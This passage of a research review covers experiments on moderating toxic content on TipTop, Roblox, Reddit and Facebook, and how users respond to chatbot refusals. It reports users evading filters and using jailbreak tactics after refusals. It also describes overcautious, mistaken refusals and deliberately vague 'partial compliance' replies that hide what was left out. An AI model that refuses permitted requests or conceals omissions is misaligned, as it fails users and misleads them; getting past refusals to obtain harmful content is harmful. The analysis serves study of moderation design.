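*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on an Indian video and image platform, which Kalra calls TipTop. Starting in February 2023, the platform replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts and left 6 million others with their usual recommendations. Users had accepted such tests in the terms of service but didn't know they were in one. Kalra's analysis covers 231,814 active users who read Hindi.

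In the first month, people with random feeds viewed 27% fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer. Sharing fell less than viewing because they shared a larger fraction of the toxic posts they saw, 18% larger by Kalra's estimate, so their tastes had apparently changed less than their feeds. They also spent 35% less time on the platform, a drop of about two and a half hours over the month.

These averages combine opposite changes. People who used to see the most toxic content saw 49% less of it and shared 34% less. They also viewed 23% fewer posts in total. Those surveyed afterwards reported spending more time on other apps, so some of the toxic sharing may only have moved there. People who used to see very little toxic content saw more of it, about 13 posts a month instead of 10, but they didn't share more.

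This last result is hard to reconcile with the browser experiment, where seeing less toxicity led people to write less of it. But the two experiments measured different behaviour. TipTop's users mostly forward other people's posts, often to private WhatsApp chats, while Facebook comments are often replies to someone else. An angry comment may provoke an angry reply without making anyone want to forward it.

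TipTop's experiment is also a poor guide to moderation. Random selection removed toxic posts along with much else that people wanted to see, so we can't tell how much of the lost time was due to the missing toxicity. A gentler change may reduce use less. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a study on the social network Bluesky in which two alternative feeds, one of them chronological, reduced exposure to contentious posts without driving people away.

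People can be affected by a change in their feed without noticing it. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues used a similar extension to hide toxic content from some of 664 people for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened in that group, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of harmless content had no such effect. The researchers suggest loneliness as the main cause, because hostile posts often come from people the user knows. Yet people who had toxic content hidden from them were no more likely than others to report that their experience of social media had changed.

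### Is notice the explanation?

The table compares the experiments with those of Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, who tested chatbots on Reddit.

| Study | Intervention | Did people know? | Compared with | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katsaros and colleagues | Prompt before posting | Yes | No prompt | Fewer offensive replies |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Deletion and warning | Yes | Hiding | Fewer violations |
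| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Hiding | No | No hiding | No clear change |
| Grüning and Katsaros | Hiding others' posts | No | No hiding | No clear change |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) | Hiding others' posts | No | No hiding | Less toxic writing |
| Kalra | Random feed | No | Personalised feed | Less toxic sharing, less use |
| Foote and colleagues | Chatbot conversation | Yes | Invitation only | No clear change |

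An intervention can tell an author that a message broke the rules, or it can change what everyone else reads. The browser experiment indicates that changing what people read can work even if they aren't told. Facebook's short threads also suggest this, because other people in them broke the rules less often after a deletion. Facebook didn't warn them and left no sign that a comment had been there.

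The evidence favours notifying people about their own messages, but it doesn't isolate the effect of notice. On Facebook, the warning always came with a deletion, and repeat offenders also couldn't post for a day, so people may have reacted more to the threat of further penalties than to the information. Twitter's prompt carried no explicit threat, but it made people pause before posting, which a notice that arrives after the message is public can't do. The researchers designed the prompt for people who write in anger and might regret it.

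Earlier research on Reddit, which Katsaros and colleagues cite, found that people were less likely to have later posts removed if moderators had explained the first removal. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, it is unclear whether explanations teach people to follow the rules or to get around them.

A direct test would take users who posted similar comments, remove or hide all the comments, and tell only a random half of the users. None of these experiments did this. Grüning and Katsaros recommend hiding posts and giving feedback to the users who wrote them, but say this combination still needs testing. In Europe, notice rules may make it difficult to leave a control group uninformed.

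The Reddit trial tested conversations with a chatbot, a stronger intervention than notice. Foote and colleagues worked with the moderators of seven communities and invited 7,393 people whose comments the moderators had removed and a classifier had scored as toxic. Of the 893 who agreed to talk with a chatbot, the researchers assigned 553 to a conversation and kept the other 340 as a control group. The chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the trial ran from August 2023 to April 2024.

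In the first wave, the chatbot quoted the removed comment and asked why the person had written it. Depending on the version, it then explained the problem directly, told stories about the harm toxic comments do, or appealed to the community's rules. Many people became defensive or found the chatbot condescending. In the second wave, the researchers made the chatbot more casual and had it begin with a general question, such as what makes an online conversation productive. The share of conversations with hostility fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which people reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. Some people expressed remorse or asked for advice. One person explained that loneliness made it easy to answer rejection with anger.

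Over the next four weeks, people who had talked with a chatbot did not differ significantly from those who hadn't in how toxic their comments were, how much they posted, or whether moderators removed another of their comments. People who had reflected on their behaviour improved no more than people who had been hostile.

Notification alone did not stop most of the control group from breaking the rules again. In the first wave, the invitation told everyone, including the control group, that a chatbot's algorithm had flagged their removed comment as toxic. About 70% of the control group still had another comment removed within four weeks. The trial tests whether a conversation adds anything to this notification. It had no group that received no message, so it can't show whether the figure would have been higher without the invitation.

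The chatbot experiment could have missed a modest benefit. In the second wave, the margin of error for the chance of another removal ran from 8 percentage points lower to 8 points higher, which would include a reduction of about 6%, like Twitter's. Also, only 12% of those invited agreed to take part, and those with the most toxic histories were the most likely to turn hostile. The chatbots may have had their best conversations with people who seldom caused trouble anyway, which would leave little room for improvement.

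Many participants already knew their comments were toxic. Some said they enjoyed venting or that the other person deserved it, while others wanted to change but found it hard not to respond in kind. Telling such people they broke a rule gives them little new information. People saw Twitter's prompt before they posted, when they could still act on what they knew, but heard from the chatbots after the argument.

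The Reddit result also shows a risk in training moderation systems on whole conversations. A reward based on the transcript would have favoured the second wave's chatbots, which drew more reflection and less hostility. But their effect on what people posted over the following month, which the transcript doesn't cover, was no better.

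## When users evade, resist or leave

Platforms often judge a moderation policy by how many messages their filters flag. If the number falls, users may have begun to follow the rules, learned to disguise what they write, or left the platform.

### Three ways to get the same result

Suppose 100 users each write 10 harmful and 90 harmless messages a week, and a filter flags every harmful message. The platform then starts warning users. Eighty carry on as before, and the other 20 all change their behavior in the same way.

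| Reaction of the 20 users | Flagged | Harmful messages sent | Harmless messages sent | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the warnings) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 100 |
| They stop writing harmful messages | 800 | 800 | 9,000 | 100 |
| They disguise their harmful messages | 800 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 100 |
| They leave | 800 | 800 | 7,200 | 80 |

Flagged messages fall by 20% however users react. A system rewarded for reducing flagged messages would do equally well in every case, even though just as many harmful messages circulate as before when users disguise them.

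Other measurements can separate the three cases. The filter still flags 10% of all messages if the 20 users leave, but only about 8% if they comply or disguise their messages. To tell compliance from disguise, the platform needs evidence that doesn't come from the filter. If users disguise their messages, 200 of the 9,200 unflagged messages are harmful, so reviewers who read a random 500 would find about 11, compared with none if users comply.

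Real users react in different ways. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found fewer violations after Facebook deleted a comment, but also, at first, fewer comments. Open resistance further complicates the count of flagged messages by raising it. If 30 of the 100 users complied and 10 others doubled their harmful messages, the filter would again flag 800.

### What Roblox users learn from the filter

Hash marks, warnings (since May 2025) and rewritten messages (since March 2026) show Roblox users what the filter catches. Roblox expects this feedback to help users learn its standards, but users trying to get past the filter can also use it to see whether their last attempt worked.

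Rewriting messages instead of masking them could reduce evasion among people who mean no harm and have little effect on the rest. Many people whose messages the filter masks only want to be understood. In one of Roblox's examples, a player swears while warning a friend about a monster, and the friend sees only hash marks. That player has a good reason to try again, but wouldn't if the filter had rewritten the message and delivered the warning. A player who wants an insult to hurt gains nothing from a polite version and may keep trying.

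Roblox's evidence on warnings is limited. It measured a 5% fall in filtered messages and a 6% fall in penalties from abuse reports for warnings and time-outs together, and both falls could also reflect withdrawal. A time-out interrupts what a person is doing, and someone who is away can't trigger the filter or annoy other players. Filtered messages and penalties could therefore fall even if people behaved exactly as before when they came back. Roblox's announcement doesn't give the effect of warnings alone or the amount people chatted.

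### Ninety-four persistent users

In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied the chat from outside the company by recording chat windows on public servers. They covered four popular games, each with one setting for ages 9 and over and another for 13 and over. Software extracted 2,040,839 messages by 105,214 users from 336 hours of video. The filter had masked at least part of 88,273 of these messages, about 4%.

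To study evasion, the researchers read 12,612 messages by 94 users whose messages the filter had masked before. These users often expressed the same thing in a different form. If the filter caught the new version too, they changed it again, and some openly discussed what the filter would accept. Much of this was swearing, but some users were trying to exchange personal details or arrange contact on another service, which is more serious on a platform with so many children.

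The study is good evidence that evasion happens and can continue through many attempts. It can't show what proportion of Roblox users would evade the filter, because of how the researchers chose the 94 users. Each had at least seven masked messages, while the average across all users was less than one. This excluded anyone who complied, left or found a disguise that worked right after their first masked message. The researchers also picked users from different games and with different levels of masking, and stopped when additional users revealed no new kinds of evasion. This is a sensible way to find out what people do, but it doesn't produce a representative sample.

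The recordings are also poorly suited to showing whether players left. The software reconnected to the games every hour, often to a different server, so a player who disappeared from the recording might still have been playing.

In the earlier choice between blocking and warning, blocking was better only if fewer than 40% of blocked users managed to reword their message. The study by Kaushik and colleagues shows that some blocked users on Roblox do manage it, but it can't show whether they make up less than 40%.

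They recommend that Roblox judge conversations as well as single messages, since some of the harm they found was visible only in context. Doing this for everyone would take a lot of computing, so they suggest using a slower, more capable model for users whom the filter has already caught many times. A message-level bandit could also select these users for closer checking, because the context for each decision can include the user's record. Closer checking would help the system recognise a user's next attempt, but the system would not learn whether a different first response would have prevented that attempt.

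### Does rewriting change what people write next?

Kaushik and colleagues made their recordings in 2024 and 2025, all before rewriting began and some perhaps before the warnings. Roblox has since improved its filter. It now sends messages that its specialised models can't classify with confidence to larger models, which are better at detecting disguised text. The company reports that the filter now misses attempts to share or request personal information a twentieth as often as before. Some of the gaps the researchers found may therefore have closed.

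A better filter also makes the number of filtered messages harder to interpret. If it catches disguised messages that the old one missed, the number can rise even though users behave no worse, or stay the same even though they behave better.

Roblox doesn't appear to have published any measurement of how rewriting affects later messages. Its *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026) comes closest, reporting "a meaningful improvement in relevant safety metrics" since the new chat system arrived, but it doesn't name the metrics or give figures. The new system also detects personal information better, so the improvement may have little to do with rewriting.

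Another change at about the same time makes any before-and-after comparison unreliable. In January 2026, Roblox began requiring an age check before anyone could chat. By the end of March, 51% of its daily users had completed one, so nearly half couldn't chat and the rest had fewer people to talk to. This alone should have reduced the number of messages that broke the rules. Roblox told Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, that it was still assessing the overall impact of the checks.

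A randomised trial could settle the question. Roblox could rewrite swearing for half of its users and mask it for the other half, then compare what each group typed over the following weeks. The comparison would have to use the messages as typed, because the filter removes the swearing from the rewritten ones. Reviewers would also have to check a sample of the messages the filter let through.

### Suspended users with other accounts

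*In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) describes two similar trials of suspensions that Roblox ran in July and August 2024, when all three researchers worked there. The first covered 511,304 users who had committed their first violation in a month. Half received a one-hour suspension and half a one-day suspension. The second covered 262,745 users with a second violation in a month, who received one-day or three-day suspensions. All users were at least 13, and the researchers excluded the most serious offences.

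In the first trial, the longer suspension reduced the share of users who offended again by 6.7%, from 27% to about 25%. In the second, it reduced the share by 8.1%, from 47% to about 43%. Total time spent on Roblox didn't change significantly in either trial, so users seem to have complied without withdrawing from the platform.

Part of the explanation is that suspended people kept playing. For a short period, the shorter suspension had ended and the longer one was still in force. During that time, the reoffence rate of people under the longer suspension was only 33% below the other group's in the first trial and 26% below in the second. They would have committed almost no violations if they had stayed off Roblox. Gleason and colleagues conclude that users probably got around their suspensions by switching to other accounts.

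The researchers could detect this because Roblox tries to link accounts that belong to the same person. A study that treated each account separately would have shown only that the suspended ones went silent. But the linking may miss some accounts, and a longer suspension gives people more reason to use one that Roblox doesn't know is theirs. Offending may therefore have fallen less than it appeared to, because the researchers would have attributed offences on unlinked accounts to other people.

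The benefit also shrank with time. Three weeks after the suspensions began, the reduction was 3.1% in the first trial and 4.6% in the second. These figures count everyone who had offended at any point since the start, so the reductions still include offences prevented while people were suspended and don't show that anyone was behaving better in the third week.

Withdrawal becomes visible when Gleason and colleagues divide the users in the first trial by their record on Roblox:

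| Earlier violations | Effect of the longer suspension on reoffending | Effect on time spent |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.6% | −5.1% |
| 1 to 4 | −9.0% | −3.5% |
| 5 or more | −4.4% | No clear change |

The players who responded best to a longer suspension also played less afterwards. Those with long records changed least in both respects, possibly because they were more likely to have a spare account. Longer suspensions led some first-time offenders to spend less time on the platform, which an operator who looked only at average engagement would miss.

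Evidence from Wikipedia is less favourable to long suspensions. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) found no significant difference in reoffending between editors blocked for more than a day and those with shorter blocks. But 30% of the editors with longer blocks left within a month, compared with 24% of the others. Moderators did not assign the blocks at random, so if they gave longer blocks to editors who were more likely to reoffend, similar rates of reoffending could hide a deterrent effect.

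### Who removes a post on Reddit

Reddit's public records let researchers follow far more people, though without random assignment. Zhou and colleagues used 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025 to compare messages from bots, named individual moderators and team accounts that represent all of a community's moderators. They scored each user for self-censorship (their term for withdrawal), resistance and compliance.

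The scores are probabilities, and their formulas affect what the results mean. The self-censorship score depends on how much a person posts after the removal compared with before. It reaches 0.5 when posting falls by 84%. A person who posts half as much scores 0.16, and one who posts as much as before still scores 0.07. The resistance score depends on the moderation rate, which is roughly the share of a person's later posts that moderators act against. It reaches 0.5 when the rate is one half, but is below 0.01 when the rate is one quarter. Compliance means the absence of both, so a person who posts half as much and has a moderation rate of one quarter still scores about 0.84 for compliance.

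Users complied most after messages from bots, with an average compliance score 0.045 higher than after messages from named moderators and 0.078 higher than after messages from teams. Self-censorship was lower after bot messages, by 0.072 compared with named moderators and 0.085 compared with teams. Resistance was close to zero for most people in every group, so the small differences between groups mean little.

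Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take an automated removal less personally because it seems to come from a rule rather than a judgment about them. They think a team account discourages people because it isn't clearly a person or a machine, which makes an appeal seem pointless. They had no data on what people felt, and bots may do better simply because they handle different cases.

| | Bots | Named moderators | Teams |
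|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation events | 10.2 million | 1.1 million | 0.6 million |
| Share about account problems | 55% | 15% | 18% |
| Share about harmful or illegal content | 0.5% | 4% | 7% |

An account problem usually means that the account is new, unverified or short of karma, a score that depends on other users' votes. A bot may remove a newcomer's post for lack of karma even if the newcomer has done nothing wrong. The removals stop as the account gets older and gains votes. Zhou and colleagues' method would count the newcomer as compliant, although their behaviour never needed to change.

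Bots also had the advantage within each category of violation, so the mixture of cases doesn't fully explain it. But the categories are broad. The one for harmful content includes both copyright infringement and sexual offences, and people may deal with the worst cases while bots remove whatever matches a simple pattern. The researchers also identified bots by the presence of "bot" or "auto" in the account name, which will have misclassified some accounts. They acknowledge that their data can't establish causes. To find out whether the sender matters, a community would have to send identical messages about similar posts and choose at random which account sends each one.

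It is also unclear how much users withdrew. Average self-censorship ranged from 0.08 after removals for formatting violations to 0.15 after removals for harmful or illegal content. But many people post less from one month to the next for reasons unrelated to moderation. A rough calculation from the distribution that Zhou and colleagues report suggests that the average for all Reddit users would be about 0.12 in an ordinary month. By that standard, removals for bad formatting did not drive users away, and removals for harmful or illegal content had only a small effect. The comparison is imperfect because people whose posts moderators remove may be newer or more active than average.

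### Explaining a removal

Every case in Zhou and colleagues' data involved a message to the user, so the data can't be used to test whether an explanation works better than silence. Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert made that comparison on Reddit in 2019 and linked explanations to fewer later removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The Reddit study was also observational. Communities that explain removals may differ in other ways from those that don't, and moderators may choose to explain to people who seem willing to listen.

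Zhou and colleagues found that longer messages went with more resistance, especially when the removed post was harmful or of poor quality. Messages that laid out their reasoning step by step went with less resistance to formatting rules but more resistance to removals over account problems. This makes sense because users who understand a formatting rule can fix the post, but they can't fix an account that is too new except by waiting. The evidence for such differences is weak, however. Of 480 tests of whether the effect of wording depended on the type of violation, only 33 remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The tests on resistance also rely on a score that is near zero for most users.

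If these patterns are causal, the best message depends on the violation. A policy that only chooses whether to remove content can't adjust the message, so a developer could let it choose the wording too.

### When a community changes its vocabulary

Evasion can also spread from person to person. In 2016, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues described an example from Instagram, which had restricted tags that people used to promote eating disorders. Users adopted altered versions of the tags, and the alterations became more elaborate over time. Anyone who counted only posts under the original tags would have seen a decline and could have mistaken it for success.

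A new tag is useful only if other people recognise it, so its spread depends on the community as well as its inventor. Users whom Instagram had never moderated could pick up the new tags from users it had moderated. Training on one user's conversation would miss this spread between users. Retraining on fresh posts would help, as long as reviewers can recognise the altered tags.

The restriction could still have done some good, because people who searched for an ordinary tag might have been less likely to come across these posts by accident. Whether that outweighs the loss of visibility to people who could offer help depends on who was searching, which tag counts don't measure.

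### After a community is gone

When a platform bans a community, its members lose their meeting place but can usually keep their accounts. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied what happened after Reddit banned several communities in 2015. According to a summary by Gleason and colleagues, many accounts became inactive, and the users who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by 80%.

The 80% figure measures change among the accounts that stayed, so the departure of the worst offenders can't explain it. Users disguising their hate speech could explain some of it, if the detection method missed new expressions. Losing a place where others welcomed such language may also have mattered more than any change of attitude. The reason makes little difference to the people who would otherwise have read the abuse on Reddit.

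A ban's effect beyond Reddit depends on how much hate speech the people who leave post elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that a banned community had 100 members who each wrote 10 hateful posts a week. Thirty leave, and the other 70 cut their hateful posts by 80%, to 2 each. The total on Reddit falls from 1,000 to 140. If those who left write as much as before on another site, the total across both sites is 440. They would have to write almost three times as much as before to bring it back to 1,000. A ban can therefore reduce hate speech overall even if many people take theirs elsewhere, but by much less than the fall on the first platform.

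A later and larger ban closed about 2,000 Reddit communities, and about 16% of their participants left Reddit. Among those who stayed, some became less toxic, but about 5% became more toxic. Average toxicity can therefore fall even when a small group resists, and a platform might want to treat that group differently.

In 2021, Horta Ribeiro and another group of researchers followed two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, to the websites their members set up after Reddit acted against them. Both communities became less active and attracted fewer newcomers after the move. But members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation on the new site, where Reddit's moderators had no control, than they had on Reddit.

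## How people respond when a chatbot refuses

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user still lacks what they wanted from it, such as an answer, a letter or a sympathetic reply, which gives them a reason to try again. On Facebook, moderation applies to what people say to one another, so someone whose comment is removed has at least said what they wanted to say, even if few people saw it.

Users can easily try again after a chatbot refuses. Rewording a request takes a few seconds, and no other users see the second attempt because the conversation is private. Even an identical request may succeed the second time, because language models generate text partly at random. If it doesn't, the user can easily switch to another company's chatbot, and the first company's logs show only that the conversation ended. But a private chat also removes some of the usual reasons for defying moderators, since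 a user can't impress followers or hurt an opponent there. The experiments on social platforms are therefore a poor guide to how people treat a chatbot.

Refusals are fairly rare in ordinary use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) put them at about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a website for trying out language models, and at less than 1% in WildChat. Most studies of how people respond to refusals collect ratings, and far fewer measure what people do next.

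### How people rate refusals

On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, sees replies from two models and votes for the better one or a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used nearly 50,000 of these comparisons to study how users voted when a model refused. Pasch trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morals, from technical ones, where the model lacks the ability or information to answer. The classifier also identified replies that raised an ethical concern but still answered.

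| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When one model refused and the other answered normally, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%. Disclaimers did not hurt a model's chances, so people seem to mind losing the answer more than reading about ethics. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because users feel judged. The gap could also come from differences in the quality of the competing answers. If one model can't look up today's gold price, the other model's figure may well be wrong, whereas a model that attempts a rude joke usually produces one.

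Ethical refusals did better in user votes when a moderation filter had flagged the prompt as harmful, and when the refusal was longer and more closely related to the request. But these voters often had the other model's answer in front of them, so they had little need to reword their requests. Pasch also excluded conversations that went beyond one exchange, about 14% of the total, partly because the later messages might include jailbreak attempts. Excluding them makes the votes easier to interpret but removes the reactions that matter most for training a moderation policy.

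*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of refusing. Its 480 participants each judged eight exchanges, for a total of 3,840. The researchers supplied both the question and a motive for asking it. For example, the question might be a request for classic jokes, and the motive either to fill a coffee-table book or to use the jokes against a group of people. The participant then saw one of five prepared replies: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information, partial compliance or a full answer.

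Participants liked full answers most, even when they had been assigned a harmful motive. They next preferred partial compliance, which means giving general information without the details that would let someone act on it. Partial compliance produced less than half as much negative feeling as a flat refusal. The assigned motive made almost no difference to the ratings, perhaps because participants were only playing a part. Someone who really wanted to hurt people would have more reason to resent the missing details.

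In the same study, nine language models rarely chose partial compliance, and six reward models scored it lower than its popularity would justify. Partial compliance resembles the general guidance that OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages, but Zheng and colleagues define it as a deliberately vague reply that doesn't mention leaving anything out. A user who doesn't notice the omission may assume the vague answer is all there is to know, and a nurse with a good reason for asking would have no cue to explain that reason. People may therefore rate partial compliance highly because it hides the refusal well, which isn't obviously a benefit to them.

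Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied technical refusals, where the chatbot lacked the knowledge to answer. Each of 599 people in the United States read replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health and law, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals. Half of the remaining answers were true and half false. Some groups saw only a statement that the system couldn't answer, while others also learned that it had found insufficient or conflicting information.

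| Refusals among 18 replies | Satisfaction without an explanation | Satisfaction with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Explanations clearly helped when refusals were rare, but when refusals were frequent, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. However, people who saw four explained refusals read each of the two explanations twice, so the repeated wording may have bothered them more than the number of refusals. The result may also not apply to safety refusals, because an explanation that mentions harm can sound like an accusation, while one about missing information points to a weakness in the system.

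People also preferred false answers to refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. The group that saw no refusals received nine false answers out of 18 and gave an average rating of 3.38. The group that saw two explained refusals received eight false answers but gave a lower average, 3.21, so training a chatbot on these ratings would teach it to guess rather than refuse.

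### What people do next

Measuring behaviour is harder. A company can't easily run a trial of refusals because it would have to answer some requests that it considers dangerous. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided this problem by using the randomness of language models, which means the same model sometimes refuses a request in one conversation and answers it in another. For example, two conversations with Vicuna-13b, an early open model, began with an identical request for a violent gangster's speech. The user left after the model refused in the first conversation, but carried on after it complied in the second.

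Kireyev compared refused and answered requests in logs from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, using only opening messages that a moderation filter scored as at least slightly risky. He measured whether the user sent another message after the first reply, adjusting for the message's content and risk score. The logs covered 15 models, four of which appeared in two different samples of traffic. Of the 19 combinations of model and sample, 13 had enough data for a fairly precise estimate.

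In seven of the 13, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. There was no clear effect in the other six. The table shows some of the results. Enriched samples are ones Kireyev selected to contain many risky requests.

| Model | Effect of a refusal on continuing, in percentage points | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −17.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | −13.4 | Yes |
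| GPT-4, January 2024 version | −9.8 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, general sample | −7.6 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, enriched sample | −2.9 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.2 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, enriched sample | +8.2 | No |

The adjustment makes a large difference for some models. With Koala-13b, another early open model, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. After adjustment, the gap fell to 3 points, with no clear effect. People who send risky requests tend to stop early whatever the chatbot says, so a simple comparison overstates the effect of refusals.

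The two GPT-4o results come from the same version of the model, so the difference between them must come from the users or their requests. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's refusals will have the same effect in a new service. People who try out chatbots on research websites may also differ from those who use a companion app or a bank's help desk.

For training, the more serious difficulty is deciding what it means when a user continues. The estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo had a margin of error from −5.9 to +22.2, so refusals may have had no effect on whether its users continued. But the messages that followed a refusal rarely suggested that users were satisfied. About 41% were empty, which prompted the model to reply again, often with the content it had just refused to give. Of the messages that contained text, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. If every empty message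 counts as a retry, about 87% of the messages after a refusal were further attempts. Jailbreaking tactics appeared in 17.3% of the messages with text, compared with 4.6% after the model had answered.

Retention figures would make these users look unaffected by refusals. A policy trained to keep people in the conversation would earn the same reward from a user trying to break its rules as from one who accepted the refusal and asked about something else.

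Leaving is equally ambiguous. People who leave may go to another chatbot, or they may just open a new conversation and try the same request there. Kireyev measured each conversation separately, so starting a new one also counts as leaving. His estimates show how refusals affect a single conversation, not whether people abandon the service.

His method could also miss differences between the requests the model refused and those it answered. If phrases associated with jailbreaking made refusals more likely, and the people who used them were unusually persistent, the estimates would understate how much refusals discourage people. For six of the 13 combinations, a hidden difference would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. A smaller difference could overturn the other seven.

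Complaints don't provide an easy alternative measure. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* sampled replies that users had criticised, replies they had praised and replies chosen at random, and found that refusals were about equally common in all three groups. Refusals were so rare that the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. Even so, searching for complaints would probably miss many unwelcome refusals.

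### Students who meet a limitation

Logs from a longer period can show whether people come back after a refusal. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages that 36 American undergraduates had exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. In about 7% of the turns they labelled, ChatGPT said it couldn't do something, which they call a stated limitation. Most of these were technical refusals, such as saying it couldn't browse the web or had no personal experience.

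Students who met more of these limitations used ChatGPT less the following week. Stated limitations had a slightly stronger negative association with later use than wrong or inconsistent answers did. Ammari and colleagues suggest that a student can challenge a wrong answer and get a correction, but has to find a way around a refusal alone.

Their other main result appears to point in the opposite direction. Students who met more stated limitations were less likely to give up ChatGPT, even though they used it less in the short term. The hazard ratio for stated limitations was 0.03, which means a 97% lower risk of quitting at any given time.

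Ammari and colleagues explain this by noting that some students reworded their requests and stayed, while others gave up. But the refusals themselves probably didn't keep anyone from quitting. Wrong answers and help with job applications each had a hazard ratio of 0.01. Students who used ChatGPT heavily had more chances to encounter all three, and they may also have been the least likely to stop. With only 36 people, the study can't separate these explanations.

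One student asked ChatGPT to answer a job interview question about why it was qualified to be a community assistant in a student residence. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how they could answer the question themselves, and got an outline, then a sample answer. Another student wanted to compare two pages of a colouring book, which ChatGPT couldn't see. The student replied with a one-word insult and the conversation ended.

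### Two reasons for rewording

The student with the interview question and the GPT-3.5 Turbo users who tried jailbreaks both asked again in a different way after a chatbot refused. The student was correcting a misunderstanding, so the best outcome was for the second attempt to succeed. But when someone rewords a request to get instructions for hurting people, every attempt should fail.

Counting successful rewordings can't distinguish these cases. In a hypothetical example, two chatbots each refuse 1,000 requests, 300 of them by mistake.

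| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request succeeds after rewording | 200 | 50 |
| Harmful request succeeds after rewording | 50 | 200 |
| All successful rewordings | 250 | 250 |

Both chatbots have the same rate of successful rewording, but B gives four times as many harmful answers and corrects only a quarter as many mistakes. A policy trained to reduce rewording in general might learn to discourage people it had refused by mistake. It might also learn to answer everything immediately, since nobody needs to reword a request that succeeded.

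Telling the cases apart requires judging whether the first refusal was right and what the final answer revealed. The user's new wording is weaker evidence, because a nurse who asks about a dangerous dose may explain that they work in a hospital, but someone with other intentions can type the same sentence. The reason for asking hardly matters when the answer is harmless, or when it is dangerous no matter who receives it. Requests are difficult when the same answer is useful to one person but dangerous if given to another, and the text of a conversation often doesn't show which of them is asking.

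A friendly tone isn't reliable evidence of good intentions. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that much of the praise in low-quality LMSYS prompts came from users encouraging the model to do something harmful. A training method that treats praise as reward would reinforce the replies these users wanted.

### Refusals in conversations about mental health

A person in distress may turn to a chatbot without trying to get round its rules or asking for anything specific. Of the 32 users in Tang's survey on mental health support, 13 had met a refusal, and six users later gave interviews. The participants volunteered, so they may have had stronger feelings about refusals than most people. The interviews can show what kinds of reaction occur but not how common they are.

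One user mentioned that alcohol made them more tired as they got older. The chatbot treated this as a request for medical advice and told them to see a doctor, which they found patronising. Another felt angry and sad, as if they were losing a friend, when ChatGPT would no longer discuss a subject. They later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell them to seek help, and pointed out that they lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. A third user switched to Google's Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT and found it somewhat more helpful.

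The interviews also complicate the case for gentle refusals. One experienced user preferred blunt refusals because they were easy to recognise, even though the first ones had made the user feel ashamed. When the chatbot changed the subject smoothly, the user found it harder to work out what was happening and trusted its ordinary replies less. Zheng and colleagues' participants saw each kind of refusal only once, so their ratings couldn't reflect a reaction that develops as people learn to recognise the technique.

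*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations in which a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word while the user becomes more hostile. The study provides no evidence that the repetition causes the hostility. A language model played all the users and was instructed to begin with mild detachment, move on to blame or frustration, and then challenge the chatbot directly, so the hostility would have increased whatever the chatbot said. The study does show that some chatbots, including a version of Llama 2, repeated themselves a great deal under pressure, although GPT-4o did so much less.

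In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse situation, in which the user refuses help that the chatbot recommends. In September 2026, they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Each conversation began with a statement about suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended a crisis line, a professional or another person, the scripted user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject.

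Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they continued. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the user refused once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner. If users dislike repeated recommendations, training on their ratings could have this effect, but the study's data can't show the cause.

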